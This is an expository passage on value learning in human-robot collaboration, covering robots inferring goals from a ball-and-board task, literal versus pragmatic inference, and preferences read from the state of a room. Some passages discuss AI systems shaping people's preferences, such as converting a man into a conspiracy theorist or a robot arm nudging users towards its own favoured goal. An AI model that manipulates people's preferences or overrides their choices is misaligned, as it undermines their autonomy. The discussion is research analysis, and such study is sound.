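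In one of their examples, a system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob dislikes the first step (−100) but likes each later one (+100), so a system that maximises the total of his satisfaction at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps. Judging every step by his original preferences avoids this, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him one. In another example, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and a system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him miserable.

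Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either permits influence the person might not want or is too cautious to be very useful. The most cautious allows a plan only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the robot doing nothing. In the ten-minute example, if doing nothing would leave the ball on the left, the robot could not move it to the right, because the original version of the person would rate that lower. Carroll and colleagues don't conclude that a robot should avoid all influence, since changing people is much of the point of a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

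Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the cautious rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They argue that influence is "neither bad nor avoidable", and that designers should set limits on it instead. One proposed limit, reflective endorsement, requires that the person not regret what happened when they look back at the end. By itself, this has the same weakness as the last row of the table, because the robot may have shaped the preferences the person judges by, so a converted Bob would approve. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with other limits, including protection against manipulation, but defining those limits requires deciding which influence is legitimate.

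Carroll and colleagues define a robot's influence by comparing what happens with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. This definition is harder to apply in physical collaboration, because "doing nothing" on a shared board could mean that the robot holds its side rigid, lets it move freely, or lets go. Each would leave the ball somewhere different, so the designer has to choose a baseline before measuring how much the robot influenced the person.

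A person's satisfaction afterwards also does not show that they wanted the outcome beforehand. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often come to value an option more after they have chosen it, mostly when their preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. Someone who stops the ball in a place that the robot favoured may therefore sincerely like that place by the time a researcher asks. Asking beforehand avoids this problem, as in the study where people named a bottle before the robot went for the other one, but people who are still finding out what they want cannot yet give an answer.

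## When the human does not know how the robot will act

People choose their actions partly by what they expect a partner to do, so to infer a goal from an action, the robot also needs the right idea of what the person believes about it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk to a goal. The robot knows that the pavement is fine to walk on and must work out whether the grass is too.

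A *literal human* just does the task. If the grass is fine, both routes are equally good, so this person takes either with equal probability. A *pedagogic human* also picks actions that inform the robot, so when the grass is fine, this person always crosses it to show the robot that it is fine. A *literal robot* assumes that the human is literal, and a *pragmatic robot* assumes that the human is pedagogic.

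Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the grass is fine, and the person takes the pavement. The literal robot's belief falls to 0.33, because a literal human would take the pavement half the time even if the grass were fine. The pragmatic robot's belief falls to 0, which is too low if the person was literal, since the grass may still be fine. But if the person was pedagogic, the literal robot's 0.33 is too high, because the person chose the pavement to show that the grass is not fine.

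### Why acting as if alone can be worse

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some assistance games the human should not act as if alone, even when the robot expects that. Their proof uses the paperclips and staples example, where a paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. If it assumes a literal human, it infers from two staples that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and from one of each that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The human can predict the robot's responses and add up the totals.

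| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| One of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

One of each is the best choice whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. A literal human would choose it only at exactly 0.5. The robot's responses are still the best ones after the human changes policy, so neither partner can gain by changing again.

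The proof shows only that some games are like this. In another test, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid before the robot had to act by itself. In one example, a human who acted as if alone went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A human who was teaching also visited the other good area. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward after the teaching demonstrations, even though it interpreted them literally. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the human's choices. A robot that assumes perfect choices expects the same path under many different reward functions, so the human cannot signal which one is right.

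### A cook who waits

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, make the robot pragmatic as well. Their human model is

$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)}$$

This is the noisily rational model, except that the value of an action, $Q$, now depends on the robot's belief $b$. An action that corrects a wrong belief has a higher value because the robot will help more afterwards. The robot uses the same formula as its likelihood. Its interpretation of an action therefore depends on $Q$, which in turn depends on that interpretation, so the method has to solve for both together.

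In their example, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. Only the salad needs spinach, and only the soup needs puréed tomatoes, which the robot has to make. On her second turn, the human waits. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach instead of waiting, so it infers soup and the pair finish the dish. A literal robot that sees the same actions fails to infer soup.

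They also calculated how often a pair would cook the right dish out of four.

| Human's rationality | Literal human and robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

No real people took part, and the comparison changes both partners at once. The model also assumes that the human can tell what the robot currently believes. Even then, the partners might settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a red button and a blue button used to request a red object and a blue object. Pressing blue to get the red object works if both partners expect it. Most people would guess that the colours match, but few shared tasks have such an obvious convention.

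### A limit on what one action can tell a literal robot

In an example that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac published in July 2026, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. After each has added one block, the structure is a stack of two, and two blocks remain. The low shape needs both remaining blocks beside the stack. The tall shape needs one beside the stack and one on top, added in either order.

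It is the human's turn. A literal human who wants the low shape always puts the block at the side. One who wants the tall shape puts it in either place with equal probability. If the robot's prior for the low shape is $b$, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A prior of 0.25 for the low shape therefore rises to only 0.40. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts the last block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human would have done no better by putting their own block on top, because the robot would then have been certain of the tall shape. When the prior is below one third, a person who wants the low shape can't get it with any move. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already describes a human who never makes a mistake.

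A pragmatic robot avoids this limit by reasoning through four steps:

1. It imagines a literal human who works alone.
2. It imagines a literal robot that expects this human and sometimes picks a worse response by mistake.
3. It imagines a pedagogic human who predicts that robot's responses.
4. It interprets the real human's action as coming from the pedagogic human.

Suppose each of the last two blocks adds 1 to the reward if it is in a correct place and subtracts 1 if it isn't. With a prior of 0.25 and a noise setting of 1 for the imagined robot, the pedagogic human in step 3 can expect these rewards.

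| Human's move | Wants the low shape | Wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

A human building the tall shape alone could start equally well at the top or the side. With a partner, the top is better because it makes the imagined robot sure of the tall shape. A pedagogic human who wants the tall shape therefore never starts at the side. If the human chooses without error, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape to 1 from any prior above zero. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible pair of policies in every game where each goal has its own signal and signalling does not lower the human's reward.

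For this to work, the human has to share many of the robot's assumptions. They have to know its prior and expect it to take their actions literally and make occasional mistakes. If they imagined a literal robot that never made mistakes, the pair would end up with the tall shape whatever the human did, so the human would have no reason to prefer either move. If they imagined one that rarely made mistakes, with a noise setting of 10 instead of 1, the better move would be worth only 0.04 more. The human also has to choose accurately. With a $\beta$ of 5, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief from 0.25 to 0.86, but with a $\beta$ of 1 it reaches only 0.40, about the same as the literal robot's limit.

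### When the robot infers too much

Milli and Dragan argue that it is safer to build a literal robot. They prove that in any game with a shared reward, the four possible pairs rank in this order, from the highest expected reward to the lowest, although neighbouring pairs may tie:

1. A pedagogic human with a pragmatic robot
2. A pedagogic human with a literal robot
3. A literal human with a literal robot
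4. A literal human with a pragmatic robot

The pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic human, so it does at least as well with that human as the literal robot does. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal human, so it does at least as well there as the pragmatic one. With a literal robot, a pedagogic human, who chooses actions to suit that robot, does at least as well as a literal human. A pragmatic robot with a literal human therefore never does better than any of the other three pairings.

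As an example, the table gives the chance that the pair builds the right shape in the block task when the robot's prior for the low shape is 0.25 and neither partner makes mistakes.

| Human | Shape wanted | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Low | 0% | 100% |
| Literal | Tall | 100% | 50% |
| Pedagogic | Low | 0% | 100% |
| Pedagogic | Tall | 100% | 100% |

If a quarter of people want the low shape, the literal robot is right 75% of the time with either kind of human. The pragmatic robot is right 100% of the time with pedagogic humans but 62.5% of the time with literal ones. Overall, it is right more often than the literal robot if more than a third of people are pedagogic.

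Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on routes that 60 people had taken through a grid. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. The robots had to infer which colours were safe.

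The literal robot did better with both groups, although its lead with the people who were teaching was not statistically significant. One reason is that the pragmatic robot is designed for people who follow the pedagogic model, but the literal model described 30% of those teaching better. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one at 90%, so the real participants must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways too.

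A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves much better, but using it did not make the pragmatic robot's inferences more accurate. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict actions well and still be poor at telling goals apart, because inference depends on how the likelihoods under different goals compare. If a model gives an action the right probability under one goal but nearly the same probability under another, the robot learns little from seeing that action.

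Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives the person more control because it responds more to what the person does, even if its model of the person is wrong. The block task supports this, since someone who wants the low shape never gets it with the literal robot, while each shape has a move that produces it with the pragmatic robot. But this reply doesn't dispute the proof, which is about average results. Control is also useful only to people who find out which move produces which shape, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have not tested whether people do.

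### A person who knows nothing about the robot

To teach a robot, a person has to know that it is learning and have some idea of what it will infer. The participants in Tao and colleagues' ball-and-board study did not know the robot's policy, so the literal model probably fits their first few tilts better. In Milli and Dragan's data, the pedagogic model better described only about 10% of the people who had no learner to teach. If 10% of people in the block task were pedagogic, the pragmatic robot would be right 66% of the time and the literal robot 75%.

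Neither model covers someone who acts to learn about the robot. A newcomer might tilt the board to the left just to see whether the robot resists. A literal robot would count this as mild evidence that the person wants the ball on the left, while a pragmatic robot might treat it as a deliberate signal and become nearly certain of it.

Newcomers may also do nothing when they should act, because they don't know that the robot needs help. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017), a person cleared cups from a table while a robot removed bottles. If the robot reached for the nearest bottle and the person hadn't moved a bin out of the way, the robot knocked the bin off the table. People who hadn't seen this had no reason to move the bin. A robot that inferred preferences from their actions might conclude that they didn't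 care about the bin.

Their robot instead keeps track of what the person has had a chance to learn. It can take the best action given what the person knows now, or one that shows the person what the robot can and can't do, so that they act differently in later rounds. Teams did significantly better with this robot than with robots that assumed people would adapt completely.

### Learning about a partner by touch

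People can learn a lot about a partner from the forces they feel. Mojtahedi, Whitsell and colleagues (2017), in *Communication and Inference of Intended Movement Direction during Human–Human Physical Interaction*, had ten pairs of people hold two handles on the same device. The leader saw one of 12 directions and had to plan a movement in that direction while keeping the device still. The follower pushed the device around within a circle of 5 cm radius and then wrote down a guess at the leader's direction. The pairs did not speak and never found out whether the guesses were right.

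After 24 practice trials, followers named the exact direction 87% of the time when a screen showed the handle's position and 83% when it didn't. Guessing would have been right 8% of the time. The researchers measured the handle's resistance in the group with the screen and found it lower in the planned direction than in most others. The evidence for the planned direction was therefore how far the handle moved for a given force, which a camera on the handle alone would not have recorded. Followers needed nearly 30 seconds per trial, which is too slow for many shared tasks.

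Mojtahedi and colleagues could not tell whether the leaders were teaching. The leaders' arms may become less stiff in the direction they plan to move whether or not anyone is testing them, in which case the leaders were literal and only the followers had something to learn. Alternatively, the leaders may have learned to respond more clearly.

In *Haptic communication between humans is tuned by the hard or soft mechanics of interaction*, Takagi, Usai and colleagues (2018) had 14 pairs of people follow the same moving target, each person with a separate screen. A virtual elastic band linked their wrists. With a stiffer band, the less accurate partner improved more. The more accurate partner did no worse, but had to work harder. In a simulation where the less accurate partner followed the more accurate one, both got worse, so this strategy does not explain the results.

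A different model matched the results better. In it, each person learns how the partner's hand responds to the target, uses the force in the band to estimate where the partner thinks the target is, and combines this estimate with what they see. Takagi and colleagues also had to assume that a softer band makes the estimate noisier. They measured this noise in eight other people, who followed an invisible target through the band alone and made larger errors when the band was softer. In the simulated version of the ball-and-board task, people may not have felt the robot's side of the board, in which case they could learn about it only by watching the ball.

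How much practice people need seems to vary with the task. *Small forces that differ with prior motor experience can communicate movement goals*, a study of whole-body movement, suggests that people can interpret a partner's forces without training. But in all these experiments people had either a human partner or no partner, and a robot's pushes may not follow the patterns people know from one another.

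### Mutual adaptation

Once people have an idea of what the robot is doing, they may change their own goal to fit it. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the study where a robot arm favoured the bottle that participants had not chosen, the robot estimates how likely a person is to make this change. If their goals differ, the person switches to the robot's goal with probability $\alpha$, called *adaptability*, and otherwise keeps their own.

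The robot doesn't know $\alpha$, so it infers both $\alpha$ and the goal. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and can tell which bottle the person is steering towards.

| What the person does | Robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Before any disagreement | 0.50 |
| Keeps to their own bottle once | 0.25 |
| Keeps to their own bottle twice | 0.17 |
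| Switches the first time | 0.75 |

The robot earned 11 for taking the bottle it favoured and 10 for taking the other one, and lost up to 0.32 for every step on which it disagreed with the person. It could therefore gain by insisting on its favoured bottle for about three steps, but only if the person was likely to switch. The joystick only sends requests to the arm, so without the penalty the robot could ignore the person entirely. Two people carrying a table need no such penalty, because the table won't move if they pull in opposite directions.

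The 51 participants each worked with one of three robots. One always went for its own preferred bottle, one followed the person's choice, and one used the estimate of $\alpha$. Participants with either of the last two knew only that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their input. With the robot that used the estimate, 9 of 16 people steered towards its preferred bottle in the last of three trials. With the robot that followed them, only 2 of 17 changed bottle at any point. People trusted the robot that used the estimate more than the one that always insisted on its own bottle, and about as much as the one that followed them.

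People therefore worked out the robot's goal from its movements and often adopted it. The researchers count this as better teamwork only because they gave the robot's bottle a higher reward. Participants had no independent reason to prefer that bottle. As with a soft goal, the person's first attempt is better evidence of what they want than their last. The method also needs a robot that already has a preferred goal, whereas the learning robots on the board started without one.

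### When both partners already know

In *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory*, Franceschi, Beschi and colleagues (2023) removed both kinds of uncertainty. A person trained on the system pushed a robot arm towards one target while the robot pushed towards another. The person knew how the robot would behave. The robot knew the person's target and had an estimate, from earlier behaviour, of how the person weighed effort against accuracy.

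In the cooperative version, the person and the robot aimed for a weighted average of their targets. For example, if the targets are at 0.6 and 0.3 metres and have equal weight, they meet at 0.45 metres. Both stopped pushing once they reached the shared target. With two other controllers, which did not compute a shared target, they kept pulling against each other even after the arm had settled, and the robot's pull caused oscillations.

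Franceschi and colleagues made these assumptions to test the controller by itself, and they say that real applications will have to do without both. In their set-up, a trained person who stops pushing has probably accepted the shared target. On Tao and colleagues' board, a newcomer who stops pushing may be satisfied, have given up, or be waiting to see what the robot does next.

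## Whether this is value learning

In value learning, a system learns its objective from evidence about what people want, instead of having a designer write it down. This at least loosely describes a robot that watches a ball and ends up holding it where its partner seems to want it. But writers use the term for very different aims, from copying someone's movements to carrying out a person's wishes after their death.

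The idea goes back to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey worried that machines built to maximise a reward signal would often work against people, because the signal doesn't match human goals. He instead proposed *value learners*, agents that can learn and maximise a utility function they don't know at the start, as long as their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function scores states. LessWrong's reference entry *value learning* quotes his recipe, in which the designer supplies "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule that gives each one a probability based on experience.

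Each possible resting place on the board defines a utility function, and the ball's positions are the evidence. A robot that keeps a belief over resting places and picks the tilt with the highest expected reward is therefore a value learner by Dewey's definition. Tao and colleagues' robot nearly meets the definition, except that its designers add movement features to the posterior. The definition is easy to meet because it leaves the hardest step to the designer, who must decide what counts as evidence.

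In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) requires more than inferring what people intend. He is concerned with machines far more capable than people, which could understand what their operators intend and still not pursue it. The board robot pursues the goal it infers, because its estimate of the goal is part of its reward function. Soares also thinks that extracting preferences from a model of the operator may be enough for concrete goals, but not when the operators themselves don't know what they intend. Someone with only a general goal has a small version of this problem, though a few minutes with the board may be enough for them to decide what they want.

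The most helpful distinction here is between ambitious and narrow value learning. In *What is narrow value learning?*, Rohin Shah describes ambitious value learning as inferring the criteria people use to judge situations and applying them to new situations. Narrow value learning produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain. Shah ranks systems by how broad that domain is, so one that learns which food a person likes is much narrower than one that learns their life goals. He counts nearly all work on inverse reinforcement learning as narrow. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* draws a similar contrast between an ambitious system that could keep pursuing a person's goals after the person died and a narrow one that learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment.

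Inferring where a person wants a ball to rest is about as narrow as value learning gets, because a belief about coordinates on one board is of little use on another, whereas a taste in food also applies to the next meal. Shah also defines narrow value learning by what the system does, regardless of what it represents internally. By that definition, the robot does narrow value learning if it puts the ball where the person wants it, which Tao and colleagues' experiment could not check.

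### The argument from what participants didn't know

The case for calling it value learning rests on three claims:

- The robot's objective depends on evidence about what the human wants.
- Nobody assigned the human a target, so the human isn't just passing on the experimenter's objective.
- The human doesn't know the robot's policy, so the robot can't be decoding a signal that the two arranged beforehand.

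The last two conditions rule out simpler explanations than value learning. If an experimenter asks someone to bring the ball to a red dot and the robot learns to help, the robot has inferred the experimenter's instruction. If the person knows that two quick tilts mean "left-hand corner" and uses them as a signal, the robot is obeying a command.

We can test whether the objective depends on what the person wants by imagining that their wishes change and everything else stays the same. The robot with a fixed objective fails because its objective would not change. The robot on the rail that ignores its own push also fails. It confirms its first guess whichever end the person wants, so its objective comes from data but contains no information about the person's wishes.

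Tao and colleagues' learning robots did better than that. People moved the ball away from its starting point mainly along one axis on the board with four walls, and along both axes on the board with open sides. The robots changed their policies to match. Some of the movement was still the robot's own, so this claim is only partly true.

The claim about the assigned target has a bigger problem, because the experimenters very probably did assign a goal, which was to keep the ball safe. Participants received no coordinates, but they had to find a position that met the experimenters' criterion of safety, and a short introduction covered the purpose of the study.

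That leaves less for the robot to learn about the person. Whether a position is safe depends on how the ball rolls, and a robot with a good model of the board could work that out without watching anyone. If one region is clearly the safest, a robot that learns to go there has learned the experimenters' criterion through the participant. The drift towards the lower left on the second board is what one would expect from people following the instruction.

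The participant may also be wrong about what is safe. Soares gives a more serious example, in which an operator's friend must go into hiding. If the machine reports that the friend is safe, the operator is satisfied whether or not the report is true. Likewise, a person who stops the run because the ball looks secure is acting on both a wish and a belief, and the robot can't observe them separately.

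The instruction still leaves each person to decide how much risk to accept to save effort. One person may want the ball as far from the edges as possible, while another accepts more risk because a spot nearer the edge takes less work to hold. Finding out whether people differed in this way would require comparing individuals over repeated runs, but the published statistics are averages across participants.

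The claim about signals holds best for the first round. After that, people could learn how the robot reacted over a series of 40-second rounds. The introduction also described the technology, so some may have guessed that the robot was learning from the ball and moved it accordingly. Even then, someone who deliberately shows a robot what they want is still giving evidence of what they want, and the assistance game allows for this. A prearranged code would be a problem mainly if the experimenter had decided what to send.

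The argument supports the conclusion that the robot wasn't inferring a position that someone had given the participant, and that it probably wasn't decoding a convention. The robot may still have been learning the instruction to keep the ball safe.

### A position and the reason for it

One objection to calling this value learning is that the target alone shows where a person wants the ball, but not why. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables better, an assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

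They also show that a small confusion between means and ends can have very bad results. In their example, an agent waits in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant state worth −1 point, and reaches a goal worth 20 points before returning to the start. Suppose the wait averages 50 steps, and the learned reward function gives the unpleasant state +1 instead of −1 because people who choose to enter it are on their way to something good.

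| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the goal | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Stays in the unpleasant state | −1 | 1 |

The agent that maximises the learned reward stays in the unpleasant state for ever, because it can hold on to the means but can reach the end only rarely. On the board, the ball is safe for as long as it rests in a safe place. The means and the end therefore occur together, and confusing them does no harm until something changes.

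Suppose someone keeps the ball in the lower left because the open edges are at the top and on the right. If an assistant then turns the board through 180 degrees, the open edges are at the bottom and on the left, and a robot that learned "lower left" will roll the ball towards the drop. Every run before the turn fitted both "lower left" and "away from the open edges", so the robot's good performance in those runs could not have revealed the mistake. Soares repeats a parable about the same problem, in which a classifier seemed to recognise tanks hidden among trees but had actually learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

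The robot can fairly be defended as narrow value learning, which is only meant to cover one domain, but it has learned what the person wants and not why. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) suggests a way to go further, arguing that human values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some values from others as well as from behaviour. A robot that knew people generally dislike dropping things could use the lower-left position as evidence about edges. Tao and colleagues' robot cannot do this because it has only two coordinates, and neither describes an edge.

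### One tilt, several explanations

Even the narrow claim that the robot has learned which place the person wants depends on an assumption about how people pursue what they want. Suppose again that a ball lies between two targets, that a person with a $\beta$ of 1 picks the better tilt 88% of the time, and that this person tilts left.

| Goal | Decision habit | Chance of a tilt to the left |
|---|---|---|
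| Left-hand target | Usually takes the better tilt ($\beta = 1$) | 88% |
| Right-hand target | Usually takes the worse tilt ($\beta = -1$) | 88% |
| None | Tilts left 88% of the time regardless | 88% |

The likelihoods are equal, so Bayes' rule does not change the odds between the explanations. More tilts between the same two targets would not change them either.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They call the decision habit a *planner*, a rule $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $\pi$. For any policy and any reward function, some planner gives $p(R) = \pi$. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function, even if the robot knows what the person would do in every state.

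It is tempting to answer that the odd explanations are needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore, with a short addition, a program for the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy.
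2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce a trivial pair. Its reward function scores 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else, and its planner takes the highest immediate reward.
3. The trivial pair is therefore about as short as any pair that fits.

Reversing both the goal and the planner also adds very little to the description, so someone who pursues $R$ well and someone who pursues $-R$ badly are about equally simple to describe. A realistic pair of planner and goal probably takes longer to describe, because it has to include the details of human bias. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim that a realistic pair takes longer to describe as a conjecture, since nobody has formally defined such a pair.

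A participant who kept tilting left is very unlikely to have wanted the ball on the right, but smaller errors are plausible. For example, someone may always settle the ball 2 cm left of the centre. They may want it there, or they may want it in the centre but misjudge where that is because they sit at an angle. The recorded positions are the same in both cases, but the robot should leave the ball alone in the first and move it 2 cm to the right in the second.

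Armstrong and Mindermann answer that the designer has to add *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, because observation alone can't supply them. The noisily rational model makes one such assumption by requiring $\beta$ to be positive. This rules out the person who prefers the worse tilt, but it does not account for the person who sits at an angle.

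Paul Christiano reaches a similar view in an essay on what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any series of observations. He considers even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of behaviour doesn't solve it, because a perfect model only lets the machine copy the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the machine also needs a theory of which actions are mistakes.

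But Christiano also says that the problem is solvable in narrow enough domains, where people act more or less rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He contrasts driving from one point to another with designing a city. Moving a ball to a safe place is much closer to driving, so this objection is far stronger against ambitious value learning than against the robot on the board. It still applies to the robot to some extent, because beginners don't make simple errors. Someone who hasn't learned how the ball rolls will tend to overshoot repeatedly in the same direction, which is a bias rather than random noise.

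### A preference or a habit of the pair

A robot may also learn a routine that it and the person developed together. Suppose the person would be content with the ball anywhere on the left, and the robot happens to move it slightly downwards. The ball settles in the lower left, the robot raises its reward for that area, and the person comes to expect the ball there and stops correcting it. Both now act consistently, but if the robot had tended to move the ball upwards, they would have settled on the upper left.

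*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* describes one way this could happen. In its model, people are more likely to adopt the robot's way of doing the task when they are more certain of what the robot is doing. A predictable robot is therefore more likely than an erratic one to get people to follow its routine, and its designers could easily mistake the resulting coordination for successful inference.

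Tao and colleagues don't treat this as a fault. They say that different ways of cooperating lead to different goals, and compare the process to a team that hovers around an area until it finds a spot that suits every member. The comparison works for two people who each want something, but the robot has no stake in where the ball ends up except through its estimate of the human's goal. A compromise between the two therefore partly reflects where the robot started.

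A shared routine can still help a person if several places suit them equally well. The robot has then learned how to work with that person without learning that they prefer one place, because they have no such preference.

### What an untouched room can reveal

Robots can also learn preferences from a scene in which nobody is acting. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) start from the idea that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

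The robot scores each possible set of preferences $\theta$ by how likely it makes the state $s_0$ that the robot finds on arrival:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

Each $\tau$ is one possible history of Alice's actions, and the model assumes she is noisily rational. Summing over these histories extends the sum over unseen human pushes from a single movement of the ball to the whole unseen past.

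For example, suppose the robot initially believes there is a 50% chance that Alice cares about the vase, and suppose she would never break it if she cared about it. She has crossed the room ten times.

| Where the vase stands | Risk per crossing if she doesn't care | Chance it survives if she doesn't care | Belief that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| On her usual route | 30% | 3% | 97% |
| Far from her route | 0.1% | 99% | 50% |

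The second row corresponds to a failure that Shah and colleagues report. When the vase was far from any route Alice would sensibly take, the robot could infer almost nothing from the vase being intact, and walked straight through it.

The method did well in the other small grid worlds. After seeing two apples in a basket, the robot learned to pick apples without any instruction. In another test, a battery had gone missing and a toy train was still running, so the robot inferred that using up batteries was acceptable if it kept the train going. A comparison robot that penalised every change from the state it first saw could not infer this. In a version with a fragile train, that robot immediately broke the train to keep it in one place.

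This kind of inference picks up what people don't want disturbed, which the board experiment misses. A person moving a ball gives no sign of caring about a glass of water next to the board, because they never go near it. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) suggests splitting the inferred reward into the task someone is doing and the things they want left as they are. The target on the board belongs entirely to the first part. The second part is largely the same across people and tasks, so it looks more like a value than the ball's resting place does.

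Another advantage is that the robot hasn't done anything yet when it first looks at the room, so it can't mistake its own effects for Alice's. It still has to separate what Alice did from what happened by itself, such as the train going round its track, and for that Shah and colleagues assume the robot knows how the world works.

The approach shares one weakness with Tao and colleagues' method. A reward inferred from a single state tends to score that state highest, just as visiting frequency favours places where the ball has already been. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, point out that without further restrictions the method could reward only the exact state it saw. They restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features that a neural network learns separately, which let them extend the idea from grids to simulated moving bodies. There,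 the program could sometimes reproduce a skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single snapshot that included speeds. They concede that some states are misleading evidence of what a person wants. If Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, a robot could wrongly infer that he prefers it that way.

### Preferences that don't fit on one scale

All these methods assume that a single function scores every outcome, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon question this assumption within the assistance game in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025). People sometimes can't compare two options. If they have to choose anyway, they may choose differently on different days, and a robot that assumes a complete ranking will interpret this as irrationality.

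On the board, one corner might keep the ball steady but close to an edge, while the opposite corner is further from the edge but harder to hold. Someone who can't compare the two corners may pick each about half the time, and so may someone who likes them equally. If the researchers make the first corner slightly steadier, the person who liked them equally now has a reason to choose it every time, but the person who couldn't compare them probably still can't, and keeps choosing both. A robot that infers a low $\beta$ from the mixed choices would be wrong about either person, since neither has made a mistake.

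Benavoli and colleagues also argue that some preferences should take absolute priority, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh an instruction to shut down. An ordinary reward function can't represent this, because a large enough gain in one term can always make up for a loss in another. Tao and colleagues get a simple version of this priority by leaving the human's decision to stop out of the reward function, so the robot never weighs stopping against keeping the ball in place.

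### Checking the answer without giving it away

In an experiment on value learning, researchers can check the robot's answer if they assign the participant a target, but then they are testing whether the robot can recover an instruction. If they leave the target open, the goal may be the participant's own, but the researchers have nothing to check the answer against.

Many researchers who study goal inference accept the first problem. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023), a human and a robot work together so that the human can pick up one of four coloured gems, and the researchers compare different models' estimates of the goal as the task proceeds. This setup suits a comparison of inference methods, but the human's wish for a particular gem is part of the design. Tao and colleagues accepted the second problem.

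A simple way to get some of both is to ask the person. In *Framing Human-Robot Task Communication as a POMDP* (2012), people taught a robot a task by pressing a space bar, and in every trial they reported that the robot had understood the task correctly. This included a trial in which the teacher pressed the bar by mistake. The robot picked up the wrong ball, then put it down after the lack of further presses lowered its confidence. On the board, though, a person's report at the end might reflect a preference that the robot had helped to form.

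It would be better to have participants privately mark the area they prefer before the robot has influenced them, and to hide the mark from the robot and its operators. Participants would first need a few minutes alone with the board, or they would have little to report. Marking an area might also turn a general goal into a specific target, so only a random half of the participants should do it. If the ball moves differently in the two groups, being asked to mark an area has had an effect.

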